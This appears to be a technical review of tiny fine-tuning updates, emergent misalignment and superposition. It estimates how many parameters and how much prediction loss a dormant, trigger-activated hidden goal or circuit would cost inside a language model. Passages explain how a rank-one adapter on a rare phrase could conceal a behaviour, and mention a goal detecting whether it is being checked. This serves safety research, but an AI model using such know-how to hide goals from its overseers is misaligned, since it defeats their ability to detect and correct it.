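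In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train LoRA adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their best version cost about $9 to train and test, and solved 13 of the 30 problems in a mathematics contest, up from 7. They suspect that the adapter mainly taught the model the format of good reasoning and left its knowledge largely unchanged.

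Even at rank one, LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model trains about 3 million numbers, because every matrix gets its own column and row. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed this limit with a method called TinyLoRA. They first split each frozen matrix into simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, and kept the two strongest. A two-by-two table *R* then sets how much of each input direction to send to each output direction. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains the entries of *R* directly. TinyLoRA instead builds *R* by mixing fixed random tables, and trains only the amounts in the mix:

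*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*c*₁*P*₁ + *c*₂*P*₂ + … + *c*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

*V* contains the input directions, *U* the output directions and Σ the strengths. The *P*s are the random tables, and the *c*s are the trained numbers. Many matrices can share the same *c*s. If all of them share a single *c*, that number controls the change to the whole network. The method resembles the 2018 method that used random directions, except that it confines the change to directions each matrix already uses strongly.

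### Thirteen numbers

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 7,500 of which are for training. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote four answers to each problem and earned a reward for each correct result. In supervised training, it learned to predict a given solution token by token. The text of the TinyLoRA paper gives a starting accuracy of 76%. Training 13 numbers raised accuracy to 91% with reinforcement learning but only 83% with supervised training. With 120 numbers, the accuracies were 95% and 84%.

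They explain the difference by how much information the model has to absorb in each kind of training. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit. A written solution contains far more, much of it incidental wording, and supervised training penalises the model for any part it fails to reproduce. Thirteen numbers may be enough to make correct answers more common but not to copy a style of writing. Supervised training had just as many numbers to adjust, so some setting of them would probably have solved more problems, but the training objective did not favour it.

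The result suggests that the change can be this small, but it doesn't show that training on ordinary prediction would produce one, because a predictor receives no rewards.

Morris and colleagues also trained on harder mathematics. Their results for the same model, all with reinforcement learning, include a different starting accuracy on GSM8K, 88.2%:

| Numbers trained | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Average of six tests |
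|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 54.5% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 55.2% |

MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and AIME and AMC are American school contests. On average, training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the improvement from full training, and training 196 gave 87%. On GSM8K, the gain from training 13 numbers was 3.6 points in this table but 15 points when measured from the 76% baseline. Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows from another group's paper, so differences in testing could account for part of any gain.

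Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed steadily fewer adjustable numbers to reach 95% of full performance, and very small updates improved only the larger models. On the six tests, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with 16 numbers gained about 29% of the improvement from full training, less than half the share that the 7-billion-parameter model gained with 13. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and the Llama models barely improved with fewer than five.

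Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, adjusting a few numbers might be enough to bring out solutions the model had already learned, while a model without that training might need many more. The gap between Qwen and Llama fits this explanation, although the two families also differ in design and in the rest of their training.

### What the small updates change

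Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models in 2,098 training runs. Their replication was not exact because they shared the trained numbers across all matrices, set the learning rate by a fixed rule, and used somewhat different training problems.

In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 91.7% of GSM8K before any training, so it had little left to gain. Training up to four numbers with reinforcement learning changed its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 by at most 1.2 points, and training 16 did no better. The untrained model also scored 75.4% on MATH-500, 13.3% on AIME and 50.0% on AMC. Morris and colleagues reported 74.6%, 16.0% and 54.5% on the same three benchmarks after training 13 numbers. The two groups used different procedures, so the match could be partly luck, but it raises the possibility that a different prompt or grader could produce much of the improvement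 without changing any weights.

The base version of the model, Qwen2.5-7B, had more room to improve. Kulkarni and colleagues scored it with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and with random sampling. With reinforcement learning, the results were:

| Numbers trained | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 88.0% | 43.5% | 64.0% |
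| 4 | 71.8% | 86.7% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| 256 | 80.5% | 88.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |

Sampled accuracy rose a lot, while greedy accuracy barely changed on GSM8K and rose about three points on MATH-500. Even with 256 numbers trained, the model's sampled accuracy on GSM8K was lower than its greedy accuracy before training. Training seems mostly to have raised the probability of answers the model was already likely to give.

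The small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B illustrates how a single number could matter so much. It often repeated itself when it answered word problems with greedy decoding, and solved only 41.5% of them. Kulkarni and colleagues tested many settings of two TinyLoRA numbers, without using reinforcement learning. The settings they found raised accuracy by 27 points on average, though the gain varied widely between runs. Part of the gain came from stopping the repetition, which a change along one TinyLoRA direction can do. The model could already solve many of the problems, and the change let it finish its answers.

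Adjusting up to four numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B changed accuracy on the two main tests by at most 1.9 points. LoRA adapters of rank 32, which have tens of millions of adjustable numbers, raised greedy accuracy on GSM8K by about 19 points in the Llama and Mistral models, but by only about two points in DeepSeek-7B. The Llama and Mistral models could evidently improve, but the few random directions available in TinyLoRA did not contain the right change.

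### A rank-one adapter for bad behaviour

Getting better at arithmetic is very different from acquiring a hidden goal. A closer example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful answer makes it behave badly on unrelated topics. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in early 2025, in models they had trained to write insecure code.

Later that year Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for smaller changes with the same effect. They trained Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. They then asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects and had another language model grade the answers for harmful values and for coherence. With rank-32 adapters throughout the network, up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and about 99%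 were coherent.

A single rank-one adapter on one matrix halfway through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was enough to make roughly 10 to 20% of the model's answers misaligned, depending on the training data, while more than 99% of answers were coherent. The matrix's dimensions imply that the adapter has 18,944 numbers, about one for every 780,000 parameters in the model. Coherence is a much looser standard than unchanged loss, so these rates do not measure how much the adapter reduced the model's predictive accuracy.

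18,944 numbers seem too few to contain a general understanding of harmful behaviour across medicine, politics and personal relationships. The original model had probably learned to represent a harmful character from human writing, and each adapter made that representation more active. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a companion paper by the same group, supports this simpler explanation. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction in the activations of one misaligned model that distinguished its misaligned answers from its aligned ones. Removing that direction from other misaligned models greatly reduced their bad behaviour, even when those models had different training data and larger adapters.

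These models showed the behaviour in answers to ordinary questions, but a rank-one adapter could also hide a behaviour behind a trigger. If the adapter's input direction matches a feature that is nearly always absent, such as a particular phrase, it adds almost nothing to the activations on most inputs. When the phrase appears, the adapter pushes the activations along its output direction. This would be enough to trigger the behaviour as long as the network already represents the phrase as a feature and can already produce the behaviour when pushed in that direction.

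### Selecting machinery and building it

A small update can select machinery that is already in the network or redirect it to a new use, but building that machinery would take much more information. The 13 numbers in the TinyLoRA experiment occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits, enough for about 26 characters of plain text. That is enough to pick one setting out of about 4 × 10⁶², but far too little to write out a method for solving word problems. The random tables add no information about arithmetic, because the researchers fixed them without looking at the problems. Almost everything the model needed must therefore have been in the frozen weights.

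Li and colleagues also shuffled the labels on 50,000 images of digits, so that a network could learn them only by memorising each one. The intrinsic dimension rose from about 750 to 190,000, or 3.8 adjustable numbers per label. The images and the type of network were unchanged, so the increase came from the arbitrary information the network had to store.

A task can have a low intrinsic dimension even without pretraining. The digit classifiers started from random weights and still needed only 750 adjustable numbers, perhaps because recognising digits is easy and a random network already computes many crude features of an image. Better evidence that fine-tuning selects abilities the model already has is that intrinsic dimension falls as pretraining continues, and that the same small update helps some model families and not others.

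How many adjustable numbers a hidden goal needs therefore depends on how much of its machinery the network already has for prediction. If a network already models planning and deception in order to predict people, using that machinery to choose its own outputs might take only a few thousand numbers, like the rank-one adapter. But the goal might also need a search over the network's possible outputs, or a reliable way to tell whether anyone is checking its answers. If prediction never required these, training would have to build them, and the results from TinyLoRA and the misalignment adapters don't show how much capacity that would take.

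The count of adjustable numbers is also a poor measure of how much an update disturbs a model. In Kulkarni and colleagues' version of TinyLoRA, a single number alters 196 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B, so it changes calculations throughout the network on every kind of text. Both TinyLoRA studies scored their models on mathematics and did not report whether the loss on ordinary text had changed. A two-byte update could make every prediction slightly worse, whereas an adapter with a million numbers would not affect predictions on ordinary text if it were inactive there.

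## Interference between features that share a layer

A small update can still disturb a network's predictions, because whatever it adds must pass through layers that carry many other features. A layer with *d* neurons has at most *d* directions at right angles to one another. If a network represents more features than that, an arrangement called superposition, some of their directions must overlap, and reading one feature picks up a little of the others. An extra function's features could interfere in this way with those used for prediction.

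### A network small enough to inspect

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its present form. Others had already suspected that networks store features this way, but Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show it happening. Most later theory starts from their model.

The input is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature. Each number is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Inputs like this are sparse, as the features of real text seem to be, since most tokens have nothing to do with music or with Martin Luther King. The network squeezes the list through a layer of only *d* neurons and then tries to recover it:

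*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of features and *h* is the list of *d* activations in the narrow layer. Column *i* of the table *W*, written *W*ᵢ, is the direction for feature *i*. To read that feature, the network computes how far *h* lies along *W*ᵢ and adds an adjustable number *b*ᵢ, the bias. The ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with each feature weighted by an importance *I*ᵢ that the researchers choose.

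With five features and two neurons, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was absent. When every feature was always active, the network gave each of the two most important features its own direction and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

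### When sharing is worthwhile

The loss has a simple form for inputs with just one active feature at full strength. Summed over the features that could be the active one, it is

*L* = Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖*W*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)²

The first sum reflects the benefit of representing features. Each term falls from *I*ᵢ to zero as the reading of feature *i* approaches its true strength. The second sum is interference, the false signal that feature *i* produces in the reading of every other feature *j*. The dot product *W*ⱼ·*W*ᵢ measures the overlap between two directions, and it is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are identical and have length one.

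A negative overlap causes no error here, because the ReLU removes it. A negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, but it slightly lowers the output for every real signal. Without the ReLU, interference always outweighs the benefit of representing more than *d* features.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one neuron. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, and the neuron's activation is the first minus the second. A positive activation indicates the first feature and a negative one the second. Errors occur only when both features are present, because they cancel and the network misses both. This happens with probability *p*², so the expected error is 2*p*². If the network instead stores one feature and always treats the other as absent, the expected error is *p*.

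Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever *p* is below one half. For features present 1% of the time, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it. Sharing does better because it causes an error only when two features appear together, while a feature that is left out causes one every time it appears. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same comparison to show that a layer with *d* rare, independent and equally important features always gains from representing one more.

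Whether a network stores a feature depends on the feature's importance as well as its sparsity. When Elhage and colleagues varied both for one extra feature, the network either ignored it, stored it in superposition or gave it its own dimension, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. A feature that does not help prediction has zero importance. Storing it still causes interference with other features, so the toy loss is lower without it, though only slightly if the interference is small.

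### How many directions fit

The overlap between two random directions of length one is a sum of *d* products, one for each neuron. Each product is about 1/*d* in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. The products mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √*d* × 1/*d*, or 1/√*d*. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a typical overlap is 0.01.

Larger overlaps are rare. The chance that two random directions overlap by more than ε, positively or negatively, is at most 2exp(−*d*ε²/2), so at least exp(*d*ε²/4) directions can fit in the layer with no pair above that limit. For 10,000 neurons and a limit of 0.1, this is about 70 billion directions. The number grows exponentially with width but is also very sensitive to the limit. With a limit of 0.05, the guarantee falls to about 500 directions, fewer than the 10,000 perpendicular ones that the layer has anyway.

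A network may be unable to read several features at once even if every pair of their directions is well separated. Three directions in a plane are as far apart as possible when they are 120 degrees from one another. But if all three features are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no readout can distinguish that input from one where none of them is active. The number of features active at the same time therefore matters more than the number stored.

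When features far outnumber a layer's *d* neurons, no arrangement can reduce the average squared overlap much below 1/*d*, and random directions already come very close to this limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) examines 40 published tables of directions. Some are weights from a language model, and the others come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a layer's activations into many rarely active features.

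Even with the best linear readout, every table's squared overlap exceeded the theoretical minimum by 0.6% to 20%. Random tables of the same shapes exceeded it by at most 0.05%. The excess arises because some features get more room than others. It nearly disappeared when the autoencoders were trained on a model with random weights, so it probably reflects what the real models had learned. In the toy model of Guo and colleagues, frequent features got more room and less noise. A rare feature in a trained network may therefore be noisier than the random estimate suggests.

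### The noise in each reading

Suppose that *z* other features are active on a token, each with strength 1. The reading of feature *i*, before any bias or ReLU, is its true strength plus its overlap with each of the others. These overlaps are about 1/√*d* in size and have random signs, so they add up to noise of about

√*z* × 1/√*d* = √(*z*/*d*)

With *d* = 10,000 and *z* = 100, the noise is 0.1. An absent feature typically reads between −0.1 and 0.1 instead of 0, and a feature with strength 1 reads between 0.9 and 1.1. The formula does not include the total number of stored features, so a layer could store a million or a billion with the same noise, as long as only 100 were active at a time.

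This value is typical, but some combinations of active features can cause much more interference. If all 100 overlaps had the same sign, they would add up to 1, and an absent feature would seem fully present. Shi and colleagues report that, to work for every combination, a fixed linear readout needs a width that grows almost as the square of the number of active features. More elaborate decoding can work with a width roughly proportional to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor.

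### A feature that fires once in a million tokens

A dormant function could use a feature that fires only on its trigger, say on one token in a million. When it fires, it shifts the reading of another feature by about 0.01, a squared error of 10⁻⁴. Averaged over all tokens, the squared error is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁰. The other features already produce a mean squared interference of 0.01, so the dormant function's feature increases it by one part in a hundred million.

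The other features interfere with the dormant feature on every token, while it hardly ever interferes with them. Suppose the function acts whenever the dormant feature's reading exceeds 0.5, which is five times the typical noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, it crosses that threshold about three times in ten million tokens. The real trigger appears about ten times in the same amount of text, so more than a fifth of the function's activations would be false alarms.

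The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the threshold and on how many features are active:

| Active features | Noise | Threshold | False alarms per ten million tokens | Triggers missed per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 32 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 200 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 4 | 17,000 |

With 100 active features, a slightly higher threshold almost eliminates false alarms and misses very few triggers. But passages differ in how many features they activate, so a threshold that works well on simple text could fail on dense text. Doubling the number of active features makes false alarms about 700 times as common at a threshold of 0.5.

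A network could also give the feature a stronger signal. If the feature fired at strength 3, with a threshold of 1.5, ordinary noise would almost never activate it. Its mean squared interference with another reading would rise ninefold, to 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still negligible. However, this protects the signal only after the network has detected the trigger. The circuit that detects the trigger must still read other features at their ordinary strengths, with the usual noise.

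Guo and colleagues found that the bell curve approximation exaggerates the largest errors in their toy model, so false alarms could be rarer than the table suggests. But real features are not independent. A trigger about financial audits would probably share parts of its representation with accounting and law, and text on those subjects could activate many overlapping features at once. False alarms would then cluster in passages that resemble the trigger.

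Someone could also cause a false alarm deliberately by choosing an input whose small overlaps all add in the same direction. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks' vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition developed.

### Interference and the loss of wider models

Interference may also partly explain why wider language models predict better. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained versions of the toy model at many widths. They controlled the amount of superposition with either weight decay, which shrinks weights at every training step, or a reversed version that pushes each feature's vector towards a length of one.

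With little superposition, the networks represented only the most frequent features. Their loss came from the features they left out, so how fast it fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the networks represented every feature, and the loss came mainly from overlaps. The average squared overlap is about 1/*d*, where *d* is the width, so the loss was roughly proportional to 1/*d* for a wide range of feature frequencies.

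Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of published language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. After allowing for the part of the loss that did not depend on size, they found that the rest fell as 1/*d* to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. The toy model predicts a power of 1. They also found that the average squared overlap between rows of each model's output table, which turns the final activations into a score for every token, fell roughly as 1/*d*.

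The evidence from real models is less direct than the close match suggests. Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured overlaps only in the output table. Shi and colleagues point out that this does not identify what limits the intermediate layers. The wider models also tended to be deeper, so width may not account for the whole improvement.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate the two effects. They write the loss as

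*L* = *a*/*T*^(1/3) + *b*/*d* + *c*/ℓ + *L*₀

where *T* measures the amount of training, *d* is the width, ℓ is the number of layers, and *L*₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the data and the design of the network. The formula fits published losses from several model families well, though the width and depth terms are less certain than the training term in Pythia, where the models cover a limited range of sizes.

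If developers split a fixed computing budget optimally between model size and training, the three reducible terms of the loss are in the ratio 3:2:1. Limited width then accounts for a third of the loss that a larger model and more training could remove. Liu and Gore attribute this third to interference, but they present their theory as a plausible hypothesis that needs further testing.

Superposition may also affect the course of training. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports that, in another toy model, a network without superposition learned features one after another, at a rate that depended on the statistics of the data. When a narrow layer forced the features to overlap, the loss followed the same pattern regardless of those statistics.

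If interference does cause a third of the reducible loss, the layers of a large model are already crowded, and any reduction in noise would lower the loss. A dormant feature would still add very little. In the toy model of Guo and colleagues, once a network represents every feature, its loss grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at a time. If that number averages 100, adding a feature that fires on one token in a million raises the average to 100.000001, which would increase this part of the loss by two parts in a hundred million. If interference accounts for 0.1 nats of loss per token, the increase is 0.000000002 nats.

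By the same calculation, a feature that fires on one token in ten would increase the loss by about 0.0002 nats, 100,000 times as much. These estimates come from applying a toy formula to language models, so their absolute sizes are uncertain. Their ratio is more reliable because it depends almost entirely on how often each feature fires.

### When a layer leaves features out

A layer can also be too narrow to represent every feature. Guo and colleagues trained the toy model with 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow layers, some features had clear directions and the others had almost none, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. As the width increased, the group without clear directions shrank until the network represented every feature. The narrow networks also used superposition, since they always represented more features than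 they had neurons.

The critical width at which the second group disappears is roughly

*d** ≈ *z* ln(*n*/*z*)

up to a constant factor. For a million features with 100 active, the formula gives about 900 neurons. For a billion features with 100 active, it gives about 1,600. Making the number of stored features a thousand times larger therefore does not even double the required width, but doubling the number active at once nearly does.

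Below the critical width, a function with frequently active features could displace other features, because the extra noise makes some of them no longer worth representing. A dormant function would hardly change *z*, so it would displace almost nothing. But when features differ in frequency, the network gives the rarest ones the lowest priority, so a narrow layer would normally leave out a feature that fires once in a million tokens, even if it helped prediction a little.

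The phases come from toy models that only have to copy their input. Guo and colleagues cite some related evidence from language models, a 2026 study in which Sarkar and Deka trained narrow models to imitate a larger one. Below a critical width of the same form, the narrow models' loss stopped falling at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to discarded features. The copying task also leaves out what a network must do with a feature after storing it, and computing with overlapping features takes far more room than storing them.

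### Abundance and scarcity in trained networks

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure superposition in trained networks, where nobody knows the true features. They broke a layer's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and calculated each feature's share *p*ᵢ of the total activation. The number of effective features is then

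*F* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

*F* is 50 if 50 features have equal shares of the activation, and close to 1 if one feature accounts for nearly all of it. When *F* is larger than the number of neurons, Bereska and colleagues conclude that the layer uses superposition. In the fullest layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, *F* reached about 20 times the number of neurons.

Bereska and colleagues then placed an extra demand on small image classifiers by training them on images altered to fool them. The effect on the number of effective features depended on how much capacity the networks had for the task. With easy tasks or wide networks, which they call the abundance regime, the number rose, to as much as twice its original value with two classes. With hard tasks or narrow networks, the scarcity regime, it fell, by up to 60% with ten classes. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features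 on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes.

This suggests that a network with spare capacity can meet a new demand by adding features, whereas a full one has to drop some. But altered images affect a network throughout training, which a dormant function would not. The feature count also depends on how the researchers set up the autoencoder, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only to compare networks. They have not tested it on models with billions of parameters. It would also be a poor way to look for dormant functions, since a feature that almost never fires accounts for almost none of the activation.

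On some tasks, networks could not use superposition without performing worse. Bereska and colleagues compressed small networks that sorted or reversed short sequences. Sorting needed about 10 effective features and reversal about 12, and performance fell once the layer had fewer neurons than that, probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so sharing neurons would cause constant interference. A hidden goal that required a search on every token, even just to check whether to act, could cause the same interference, while one that stayed inactive until a simple trigger appeared would avoid it on nearly all text.

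## Fitting whole circuits into a shared network

A hidden goal needs circuits as well as stored features, and those circuits must share neurons with the circuits that make predictions. Shi and colleagues list seven quantities that researchers call capacity, and warn that the number of directions that fit in a layer is not the same quantity as the number of functions the layer can compute.

A network computes in superposition when it performs more computations than it has neurons, with each neuron taking part in several of them. This takes much more capacity than storing features in superposition. An absent feature adds nothing to the activations, but the weights of an unused circuit stay in place on every input. A circuit with several steps also has to work from the slightly wrong results of its earlier steps.

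### A lower limit on parameters

The simplest computation on two features is an AND gate, which outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. One gate might detect text that is in French and about wine. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) asked how large a network must be to compute a list of *m*′ such gates, in a set order, when at most two features are present at a time.

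Their lower limit comes from counting. Suppose that engineers fix the design of the network and can change only its parameters. Even for one fixed set of pairs, the gates can appear in *m*′! different orders, and each order is a different function that needs its own parameter settings. A string of *B* bits has only 2ᴮ settings, so

*B* ≥ log₂(*m*′!) ≈ *m*′ log₂ *m*′

For a million gates, log₂(*m*′!) is about 18.5 million bits, or 1.2 million parameters of 16 bits each. A square table of weights with that many parameters would connect about 1,075 neurons. In general, *n* neurons joined by a few square tables can compute at most *n*²/log *n* features, up to a constant factor.

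Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing gates. The critical-width formula for the toy model gives about 26 neurons for storing a million features when two are active, and about 40 for a billion, again up to a constant factor. Computing a billion gates would take about 42,000 neurons by the counting argument.

The argument holds however the network uses its parameters, so no design can get around the limit. Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that give wrong answers on a fixed share of inputs, as long as the share is below half. They also describe a network that comes close to the limit, with about √*m*′ log *m*′ neurons. Each gate has its own random set of neurons, which receive both of the gate's input features. One feature alone is too weak to activate the set, so it activates only when both are present. The next step averages over the set, which reduces the noise from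 other gates that share some of its neurons.

The limit applies to most lists of gates, but a list with a pattern could have a much shorter description. An extra function might therefore need few additional bits if most of it repeats something the predictor already computes. The limit is also weaker when the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

### Many gates from few neurons

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied a network that computes the AND of every pair of features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious method uses one neuron for each. Their method connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and sets its bias so that it activates only when at least two of them are present.

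To compute whether a particular pair of features is present, the network averages all the neurons connected to both. If both features are present, all of these neurons are active. If only one is present, a neuron is active only when it is also connected to another feature that is present. This is rare if few features are present at once, so the average is close to 0.

When each input feature has its own neuron, the number of neurons needed for the gates grows only as a power of log *m*, where *m* is the number of features. When the inputs are already in superposition, one layer needs about √*m* neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. These counts don't contradict Adler and Shavit's limit, even though there are about *m*²/2 gates. A network that always computes the gate for every pair doesn't need to record in its parameters which gates to compute, and the neuron count leaves out the weights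 that read off each answer.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights approximately computes the AND of every pair of features. A network may therefore contain the AND of two features without having learned it. If a hidden goal's trigger were a combination of two features, the network might only have to learn to read that combination.

Reading many gates accurately still takes a wide layer. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the width at which a layer can supply every pairwise AND correctly from randomly arranged features. For a million features with 100 active, its leading-order formulas give between about 20,600 and 29,500 dimensions, depending on how strictly one counts errors and how well one sets the thresholds. The storage formula gives about 900, up to a constant. Because the gates share feature readings, a chance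 error in one reading can make many gates fail together.

Errors would grow quickly if such layers followed one another directly. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate them with error-correction layers, which move readings near 0 closer to 0 and readings near 1 closer to 1. A network of width *d* can then run a circuit about *d*^1.5 gates wide, ignoring logarithmic factors, for many steps. If *d* is 10,000, the circuit can be about a million gates wide. Half the network's layers only remove noise, and they work only because every correct value is 0 or 1.

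### Small networks inside a large one

A search or a plan would probably need more than simple gates. A construction published in 2025 fits whole small networks into a larger one. It replaced an earlier version in which the errors grew too much from layer to layer.

Suppose there are *T* circuits, each a small network with *d* neurons per layer, and a large network with *D* neurons per layer. The circuits have more neurons in total than the large network, so *Td* is greater than *D*. At most *z* circuits are active on any input. The construction represents each circuit neuron by *S* neurons in the large network, each of which also serves other circuits. The weights of one layer are then

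*W* = Σ *E*ₜ*w*ₜ*U*ₜ

with one term for each circuit *t*. The readout *U*ₜ estimates the circuit's activations in the previous layer by averaging the *S* copies of each neuron. The small table *w*ₜ contains the circuit's own weights, and the embedding *E*ₜ copies the results onto the neurons assigned to the circuit in the next layer.

The assignment keeps collisions small. Neurons from the same circuit never share a neuron in the large network, because they are often active together. Neurons from different circuits share at most one of their *S* copies, so a collision with one active neuron can shift a reading by at most 1/*S* of that neuron's strength. The assignment also changes from layer to layer so the same circuits don't keep colliding.

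In this construction, an inactive circuit's activations must be exactly zero and stay at zero despite a small amount of noise. A negative bias can provide this.

The large network makes errors of three kinds:

- **Overlap error** occurs when an active circuit writes to neurons that other circuits also read. Its typical size is √(*zd*/*D*), compared with a signal of 1.
- **Propagation error** occurs when the next layer's weights process errors from the layer before. In active circuits it is typically about √(*zTd*²/*D*²) from the second layer onwards, and it is the largest error overall.
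- **Switching error** occurs when noise turns a neuron on or off at the wrong time. It is negligible while the noise is small.

### How inactive circuits pass on noise

Overlap error depends on how many circuits are active, but propagation error depends on the total number, including inactive ones. Suppose circuit A is active and circuit B is not. In the first layer, A activates a neuron that B also uses, so B's readout is slightly above zero. In the second layer, B's weights multiply this small error and send it to B's neurons. Most of these neurons are off, and the error is too weak to turn them on. But if A is using one of them, it is already on, and the error passes through it into A's result.

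The size of the error follows from these two steps. A squared error of about *zd*/*D* enters each inactive circuit, and about *d*/*D* of it returns to a given active circuit. With *T* circuits contributing independently, the squared error is

*T* × (*zd*/*D*) × (*d*/*D*) = *zTd*²/*D*²

Inactive neurons block most of the noise, so each layer adds about the same amount to the squared error, and the error itself grows as the square root of depth. If all the neurons were on, each layer would instead multiply the noise from the previous layer by about √(*Td*/*D*), which is greater than 1 whenever the circuits together have more neurons than the large network. The noise would soon overwhelm the signal.

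The formula also limits how many circuits can fit. The network should work for every possible combination of active circuits, and there are roughly *T*ᶻ combinations. The largest of *N* random errors is about √(2 ln *N*) times the typical one, so the worst squared error is roughly *z*²*Td*² ln *T*/*D*², ignoring constants. It has to stay below 1, which gives

*T*_max ≈ *D*²/(*z*²*d*²)

up to logarithms. Each circuit has *d*² weights per layer and the large network has *D*², so with one circuit active the limit is roughly one circuit weight for every weight in the large network. This agrees with Adler and Shavit's counting argument, although it comes from noise rather than information. Doubling the number of active circuits reduces the limit to a quarter.

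### Adding one more circuit

Consider a network with 10,000 neurons per layer that contains 10,000 circuits of width 10, with one active at a time. The circuits have 100,000 neurons per layer in total, ten times as many as the network. The squared propagation error in the second layer is

1 × 10,000 × 10² / 10,000² = 0.01

so the typical error is about 0.1. It would reach about 0.32 after ten such layers and would be as large as the signal after a hundred, unless some layers removed the noise. The limit is a million circuits before logarithms and about 46,000 if the worst case has to stay below 1.

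Adding one more circuit of the same size increases the squared error by one part in 10,000, and the error by about 0.005%. A circuit that carried out a search might be much wider. If it were 1,000 neurons wide, it would have a million weights per layer, as many as the other 10,000 circuits together. If every weight counts equally, adding it would double the squared error and raise the error by about 41%.

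This last step extends the published result, which covers only circuits of equal width. The noise a circuit passes on actually depends on the sum of its squared weights, and a wide circuit usually has smaller weights because each of its neurons adds up more inputs. The effect could therefore be much smaller:

| Circuit added | Extra weights per layer | Typical error | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
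| None | 0 | 0.1 | – |
| Width 10 | 100 | 0.100005 | 0.005% |
| Width 1,000, weights as large as the others' | 1,000,000 | 0.141 | 41% |
| Width 1,000, weights a tenth as large | 1,000,000 | 0.1005 | 0.5% |

These increases occur even while the added circuit is inactive, so they don't depend on how rarely it acts. The dormant feature considered earlier added almost nothing to the loss because it interfered with other features only when it was present, but a dormant circuit adds a little noise to the active circuits on every token. If interference raises the loss by 0.1 nats per token, as assumed earlier, and this increase is proportional to the squared error, one more circuit of width 10 would raise the loss by a further 0.00001 nats. This is about 5,000 times as much as a feature that appears once in a million tokens would add. The increase is still tiny, and training might reduce it further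 by placing the circuit on neurons that common circuits rarely use.

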